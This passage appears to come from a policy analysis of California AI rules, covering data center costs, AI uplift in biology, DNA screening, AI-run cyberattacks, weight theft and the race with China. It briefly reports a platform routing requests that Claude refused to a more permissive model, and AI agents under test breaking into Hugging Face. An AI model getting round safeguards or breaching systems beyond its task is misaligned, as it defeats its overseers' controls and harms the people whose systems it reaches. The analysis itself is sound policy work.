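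The state can reduce that risk by making data centers pay for their connections in advance and commit to a minimum payment for several years. Data center developers object that this ties up capital and encourages them to build in other states. But the state probably should not try to attract a project that is worth building only if households pay for its power lines.

California's legislature has moved cautiously on data centers' electricity costs. SB 57, which Newsom signed in October 2025, has the Public Utilities Commission assess whether data centers are shifting costs to other customers, with a report due by January 2027. Its author originally wanted a special electricity rate to protect other customers directly. The report should at least give the new legislature a basis for deciding whether such a rate is necessary.

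Water is a more local problem. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, typically about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center running at full power would use about 4.3 million liters a day, as much as several thousand homes. California's farms use far more, but this demand could strain a small town's supply and force the town to pay for new wells or pipes. Closed cooling systems use much less water but usually more electricity, so a strict limit on water use can raise power costs.

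In the same month that he signed SB 57, Newsom vetoed AB 93, which would have required data centers to report their water use. He didn't want to impose rigid reporting rules on the industry before the state understood their effects on businesses and consumers. The veto spared operators some paperwork and kept details of their facilities from competitors. It also left local water agencies to plan for new demand without reliable figures on how much water existing data centers use.

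## Estimating the effects on security

When legislators say "security," they may mean protecting residents from AI-assisted attacks and accidents, protecting AI models from theft, or keeping the United States ahead of its rivals.

A rule can serve one of these goals and harm another. If a developer has to publish its security plan in detail, customers can judge the plan, but thieves can also study it. A delay before release gives a company time to fix its safeguards, but also gives its competitors time to catch up.

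### Biological attacks

AI models answer hard biology questions very well. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Laboratory work also takes practical skill, so a model that answers such questions correctly may still be little help to an untrained person.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the largest randomized trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the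 filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI users did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8% against 55.3%, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. They also got further through the work, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62 times.

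The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one project, which the participants didn't have to do.

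The models were the other limitation. In the original analysis, 12 of the 56 AI users who had requested the right materials for one DNA assembly task succeeded, a rate of 21%. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41%. Some of the others might have failed anyway, but bad advice from the models clearly explains part of the result, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

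AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Experts with only the internet had scores on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

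AI agents might also enable harm by operating specialized biological design software for people who lack the training. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) tested seven models and found that they could choose suitable software and perform many of the first steps, but not reliably. Inventing new threats seems harder still. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic experts who tried to get ideas for novel biological threats from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, and found it weak at the task.

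Skeptics of the risk can cite the laboratory trial to argue that the need for hands-on skill still protects the public. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn. The fairest reading is that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at the bench and that newer ones probably give more. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the size of any increase is unknown.

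A small increase in the chance of a disaster this large could still justify an inexpensive rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. If that chance rose from 0.5% to 1% a year and an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would rise by $5 billion a year. A rule that cost $15 million a year would pay for itself by preventing 0.3% of that increase.

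### Screening orders for DNA

A developer's safeguards apply only to its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers then set it to use a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company did not claim that the scientists meant any harm, but the case shows how easily someone who did could avoid one careful developer's safeguards by using another model.

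AB 1864, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, regulates companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to order and manufacturers of the benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs either made-to-order DNA or RNA or one of these machines. The safeguard therefore works whether the buyer got help from a Californian model, a Chinese one, stolen weights or a textbook.

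Companies must follow a federal screening framework from September 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The company compares each order with known dangerous sequences.
2. If it finds a match, it checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Buyers of benchtop machines get a similar check.
3. It reports the order if it can't resolve its doubts about the customer.
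4. It keeps records of orders and protects its own computer systems.

Screening applies to sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA. The federal framework lowers that to 50, but the state will not enforce the lower limit until 13 October 2027. A lower limit makes it harder to order a dangerous sequence in pieces, but it may also flag more harmless orders, because related organisms share short stretches of DNA.

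The framework was written for federally funded laboratories, but AB 1864 makes it compulsory for anyone who produces these materials in California or sells them to a customer there. Each company must state publicly that it complies. The bill sets a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a year of violations, and only the attorney general can sue (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026).

Newsom had vetoed an earlier screening bill in 2021 because he objected to its fees and doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach to an international problem. The new bill avoided the fees by creating no state program, and the Assembly gave it final approval 77–0. The Senate committee received no letters of opposition. Supporters told the committee that many firms already follow the framework, so the law will probably add little cost for them and mostly affect competitors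 that don't screen.

Newsom's earlier doubt is still partly valid, because a buyer in another state can order from a company that doesn't screen and does no business in California. The law also fixes the 2024 version of the framework until the legislature amends it, so a federal replacement wouldn't change California's standard, whether it was weaker or better. The fixed standard could become a problem if AI design tools become able to produce harmful sequences that don't resemble anything in the databases.

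### Cyberattacks and accidents

The evidence on cyberattacks comes from real cases rather than experiments. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and broke into a small number of them.

A year later Anthropic reported that criminals, political activists and lone individuals were working in much the same way. One Russian-speaking espionage group had agents test its malware against security software and rewrite any that the software detected. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another member collected sign-in tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly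 all the work.

These cases show that attackers can use AI to do work that once took a skilled team, but not how much total harm has increased. Anthropic chose the most notable examples, saw only the attacks that used its own models, and had no comparison group of attackers without AI. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. That could mean the safeguards work, or that Anthropic failed to detect some attacks. Defenders also use AI to find and repair flaws.

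AI agents can breach security without anyone intending an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, so a rule aimed only at malicious customers would not have covered them. Containing tests better would help against such accidents, but it would not stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computers.

### Protecting power, water and communications

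An attack on a power grid or water system could hurt far more people than a theft of data. California began to study this risk in 2023, when an executive order on generative AI called for a confidential analysis of threats to energy infrastructure. SB 896, enacted in 2024, requires Cal OES to analyze, on an ongoing basis, how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through attacks that might cause mass casualties. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, he said the work would extend to water providers and then to communications companies.

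Another statute, AB 979 of 2025, directs the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, to write a playbook for sharing information about threats among AI companies, state contractors and public agencies. This could be useful if a utility that discovers a threat can warn the others before they are attacked.

Outsiders can't easily judge the results, because the legislature gets only a high-level summary of the threat analysis. Withholding the details is reasonable, since a full list of weak points would help an attacker. But the analysis improves security only if utilities act on it, and SB 896 doesn't require them to do anything. Many of California's more than 7,000 public water systems are small. If an attacker can take over a network in three hours, a water district whose only computer specialist works from nine to five may not learn of the attack until the next morning.

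The most useful measures are fairly ordinary. A utility can keep its pumps and switches off the internet, require a second form of identification from staff, and practice running its equipment by hand. Like DNA screening, these defenses work whichever model the attacker uses. They also cost AI developers nothing, so they avoid most of the argument over competition. The state could spend a small part of its AI tax windfall on grants to districts that can't afford these measures.

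### Protecting models from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that let customers and investors compare how companies protect unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

More detail would make the disclosures more useful to both customers and thieves. Suppose a model's file is 1,000 gigabytes (a trillion parameters at one byte each), and the developer's system raises an alarm if more than 10 gigabytes leave a server in a day. A thief who has read about that limit can take 9 gigabytes a day and have the whole model in about 111 days. Without the disclosure, the thief would have to guess the limit and would set off the alarm by guessing too high.

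A company can safely publish some facts about its security, such as a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights, because knowing the rule helps a thief little. It can redact more sensitive details, such as the limit that triggers an alarm, but it could also use a redaction to hide that it has no alarm. An outside specialist could solve this problem by inspecting the system in confidence and publishing only an overall grade. RAND proposed a suitable scale in 2024, with five security levels, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable governments. The state should avoid collecting every developer's detailed plans in one office, because that office would be an obvious target for spies.

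A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, without obtaining its weights, and the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which it said used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in the outcome, but OpenAI and Google have complained of similar campaigns.

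SB 53's requirement on weights doesn't cover this kind of copying. Developers can check their customers' identities more strictly, though this reduces customers' privacy somewhat. They can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, as Anthropic now does by showing only a summary. That makes copying harder, but leaves independent researchers with less evidence of how the model reached a decision.

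### The argument about China

The strongest argument against slowing California's developers is about security. The best models find software flaws, so whoever has these models first can repair its own systems before an enemy attacks. The models may also have military uses. If automated research lets each model speed up work on the next, a short lead could grow into a long one. California's laws bind the companies most willing to test their models and talk to officials, but not a Chinese developer that releases its weights without safeguards. Slowing the careful companies could therefore leave the world using more dangerous models.

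Thierer made part of this case to Congress, calling for a national framework so that the United States can compete with China. He added that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier models. He is right that they lack the intelligence. This lack matters most for a rule like SB 27, under which state officials would decide how fast companies may go, and hardly at all for a duty to publish a safety plan.

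Recent measurements show that closed models have only a short lead over open-weight ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reported a larger gap in cybersecurity.

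These numbers partly support the competition argument. A rule that delayed every Californian release by three months could eliminate the public lead in general ability and about half of the lead in cybersecurity. The true lead is probably longer because American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, though Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models.

The short gap also gives California a reason to prepare for dangerous abilities that no developer in the state controls. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability within a year. Safeguards on closed models delay wider access to such abilities, and the state can use the delay to strengthen DNA screening and water systems.

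If followers are copying the leader, a delay to the leader would shorten the gap by less than the length of the delay. Suppose a follower is three months behind and half of its progress depends on the leader's models. If the leader stops for a month, the gap shrinks to two and a half months. If the follower works entirely on its own, the gap shrinks to two. Nobody knows the real share, but the more followers depend on copying, the more a developer can protect its lead through better security. If they depend on it heavily, a strict rule requiring developers to prevent theft could help the United States compete, even if it slowed the developer slightly.

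### How much a delay matters

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later than they otherwise would.

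That is about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing and its competitors haven't stopped. But the estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and nobody will be able to check it directly.

If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens both opponents' claim that a six-week delay at one company would hand the lead to China and supporters' claim that such a delay would give society much more time to prepare. The delay's value depends almost entirely on how the company uses it. It would achieve very little if the company only waited, but it could prevent another break-in if the company spent the time isolating test agents.

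A limit on all the leading developers at once could postpone dangerous capabilities by much more than a few days, but it would also give foreign developers their best chance to catch up. The case for a limit of this kind is therefore much stronger if other countries accept similar ones. SB 27 comes closer to such a limit than any other California bill, while SB 53 causes so little delay that it should have almost no effect on the race.

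### Whether accidents slow the industry too

Supporters of regulation reply that accidents also delay companies. OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its most capable models when it paused in September 2026, and the state's lawsuit may distract its engineers for years. A worse accident could turn the public against the whole industry and lead to much harsher laws.

In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo kept operating and expanded. The accident ended a careless company's business without stopping the industry, which is close to what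 a regulator would want.

Nuclear power, the usual example of an industry that lost the public's trust, is an imperfect one because American utilities were already canceling reactors over rising costs before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Suppose extra testing adds one week to each of a developer's four releases a year, for a total of four weeks, and a serious accident would stop its work for 26 weeks. In terms of lost time alone, the testing is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of such an accident by at least 15 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. Testing that adds one day per release needs a reduction of only about two points. The argument about trust therefore supports quick, well-chosen checks much more strongly than long waits. This calculation leaves out harm to people, and preventing that harm is the main reason for the rule.

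### Comparing the options

The ratings below are judgments, because nobody has measured how much any of these policies reduces attacks, accidents or thefts.

| Option | Expected security gain | Main way it fails | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety plans** (SB 53) | Small: outsiders can compare promises with conduct | Companies promise little | Weak: less than a year of experience |
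| **Confidential reports of near misses and stolen weights** | Moderate: the state can warn others before more harm occurs | Companies that monitor less also report less | Moderate in aviation, weak for AI |
| **Evaluators assigned by the state** | Moderate: they can find flaws that a company missed or hid | Qualified people are scarce, and each one adds a risk of leaks | Strong for pollution audits, weak for AI |
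| **DNA screening** (AB 1864) | Moderate to large against biological attacks, whichever model the attacker used | Attackers buy from companies outside the law's reach | Moderate: the method is clear, but its effect on attacks is unmeasured |
| **Stronger defenses for utilities** | Moderate to large against cyberattacks, whichever model the attacker used | Small utilities lack money and staff | Good for basic precautions, weak for AI-run attacks |
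| **Confidential checks on weight security** | Large if they stop a theft, since nobody can recall a stolen model | Insiders or foreign governments get through, and rivals copy the model's answers instead | Weak: companies seldom disclose thefts |
| **Emergency shutdown power** | Large in rare cases, but none against downloaded or stolen copies | Nobody notices the danger in time | Weak: a few company pauses and one federal withdrawal order |
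| **Delays or caps on frontier research** | Small for one company, larger if all the leaders are covered | Foreign developers catch up, or companies waste the time | Weak: mostly forecasts |
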